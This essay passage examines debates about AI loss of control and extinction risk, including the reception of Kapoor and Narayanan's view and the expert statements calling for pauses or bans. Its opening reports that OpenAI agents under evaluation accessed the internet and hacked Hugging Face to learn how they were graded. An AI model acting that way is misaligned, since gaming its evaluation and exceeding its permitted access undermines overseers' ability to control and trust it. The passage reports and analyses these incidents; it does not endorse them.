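The case for normal technology relies on organisations controlling their AI systems, and in 2026 OpenAI repeatedly failed to do so. By 16 October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In the best-known case, hundreds of agents being evaluated gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

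These events bear on loss of control more directly than the experiments Ahuja described in 2025, in which the models only answered questions. The OpenAI agents took unauthorised actions because those actions helped with the task. This illustrates, on a small scale, Hinton's argument that gaining more control may be useful to a system with almost any goal.

The incidents do not show that extinction is likely. The agents were trying to get a better score, and nothing about the Hugging Face case suggests that they wanted to harm people. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that the agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, and that known methods would have prevented the attack. An extinction scenario needs systems that can conceal their plans, resist determined efforts to stop them and find some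 means of killing billions of people, and the incidents offer little evidence on whether AI systems could do any of this.

Popular accounts sometimes blurred the difference. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, described the agents as a succession of secret AI "civilizations". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" but objected to Patel's language.

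Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They side mostly with security specialists, who blame the incidents on poor safeguards, against safety researchers who see them as a crisis of alignment. But they say that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

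The second admission may be more damaging than Kapoor and Narayanan allow. Their story about the paperclip robot assumes that testing is a safe stage, where bad behaviour is found before it does serious harm. At OpenAI, the agents broke out during a test. But people discovered the behaviour while the harm was small, and the public reacted fiercely, as their theory of gradual change would predict.

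Narayanan now qualifies the theory, saying in his lecture that it holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In his autumn note, he argued that fully closed-loop self-improvement was a better target for regulation than superintelligence or thresholds of computing power. The pause letter's organisers had suggested a computing-power threshold, so he still disagrees with them about the method, but he agrees that there is a point at which people could lose control.

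In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Much of the remaining disagreement is about speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two researchers how likely it was that an explosion in AI capability would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it around 20%. Even the lower estimate is very high for an event that Gomez's side once treated as fantasy.

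### What had the signatories agreed to?

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the extinction statement and regretted it within two days. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had read the statement as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him. He conceded that he should have paid more attention to that word, and he agreed with Lazar and colleagues that more urgent risks deserved more weight.

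Hendrycks had kept the statement short so that people with different views could sign it, and Schneier's case shows the drawback of doing so. His case may be unusual, since "extinction" is an ordinary word that most signatories presumably noticed. But the MIT students who questioned signatories of the pause letter also found many who did not share its apocalyptic scenario. A long list of names is good evidence that many experts wanted governments to take AI more seriously, but much weaker evidence of what they thought would happen.

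The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". According to The Decoder, more than 1,000 people signed it. Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari signed again, and Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, joined them. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, also signed.

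In some ways the new statement was better designed. It set conditions instead of a six-month period, and it targeted machines that could outperform people at nearly every cognitive task rather than the next model after GPT-4. Companies could accept it and keep selling their existing products.

The later statement did not end the confusion over meaning. Russell said the signatories were not asking for "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only for adequate safety measures, while The Decoder and presumably many signatories understood it as a ban. The statement did not stop the labs either. But its demand for public support took up a question that Lazar and colleagues had raised in criticizing the 2023 statement, whether a democratic majority supported creating such systems at all. OpenAI put forward two principles in November 2026, on limits and on safeguards, and neither requires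 such a majority.
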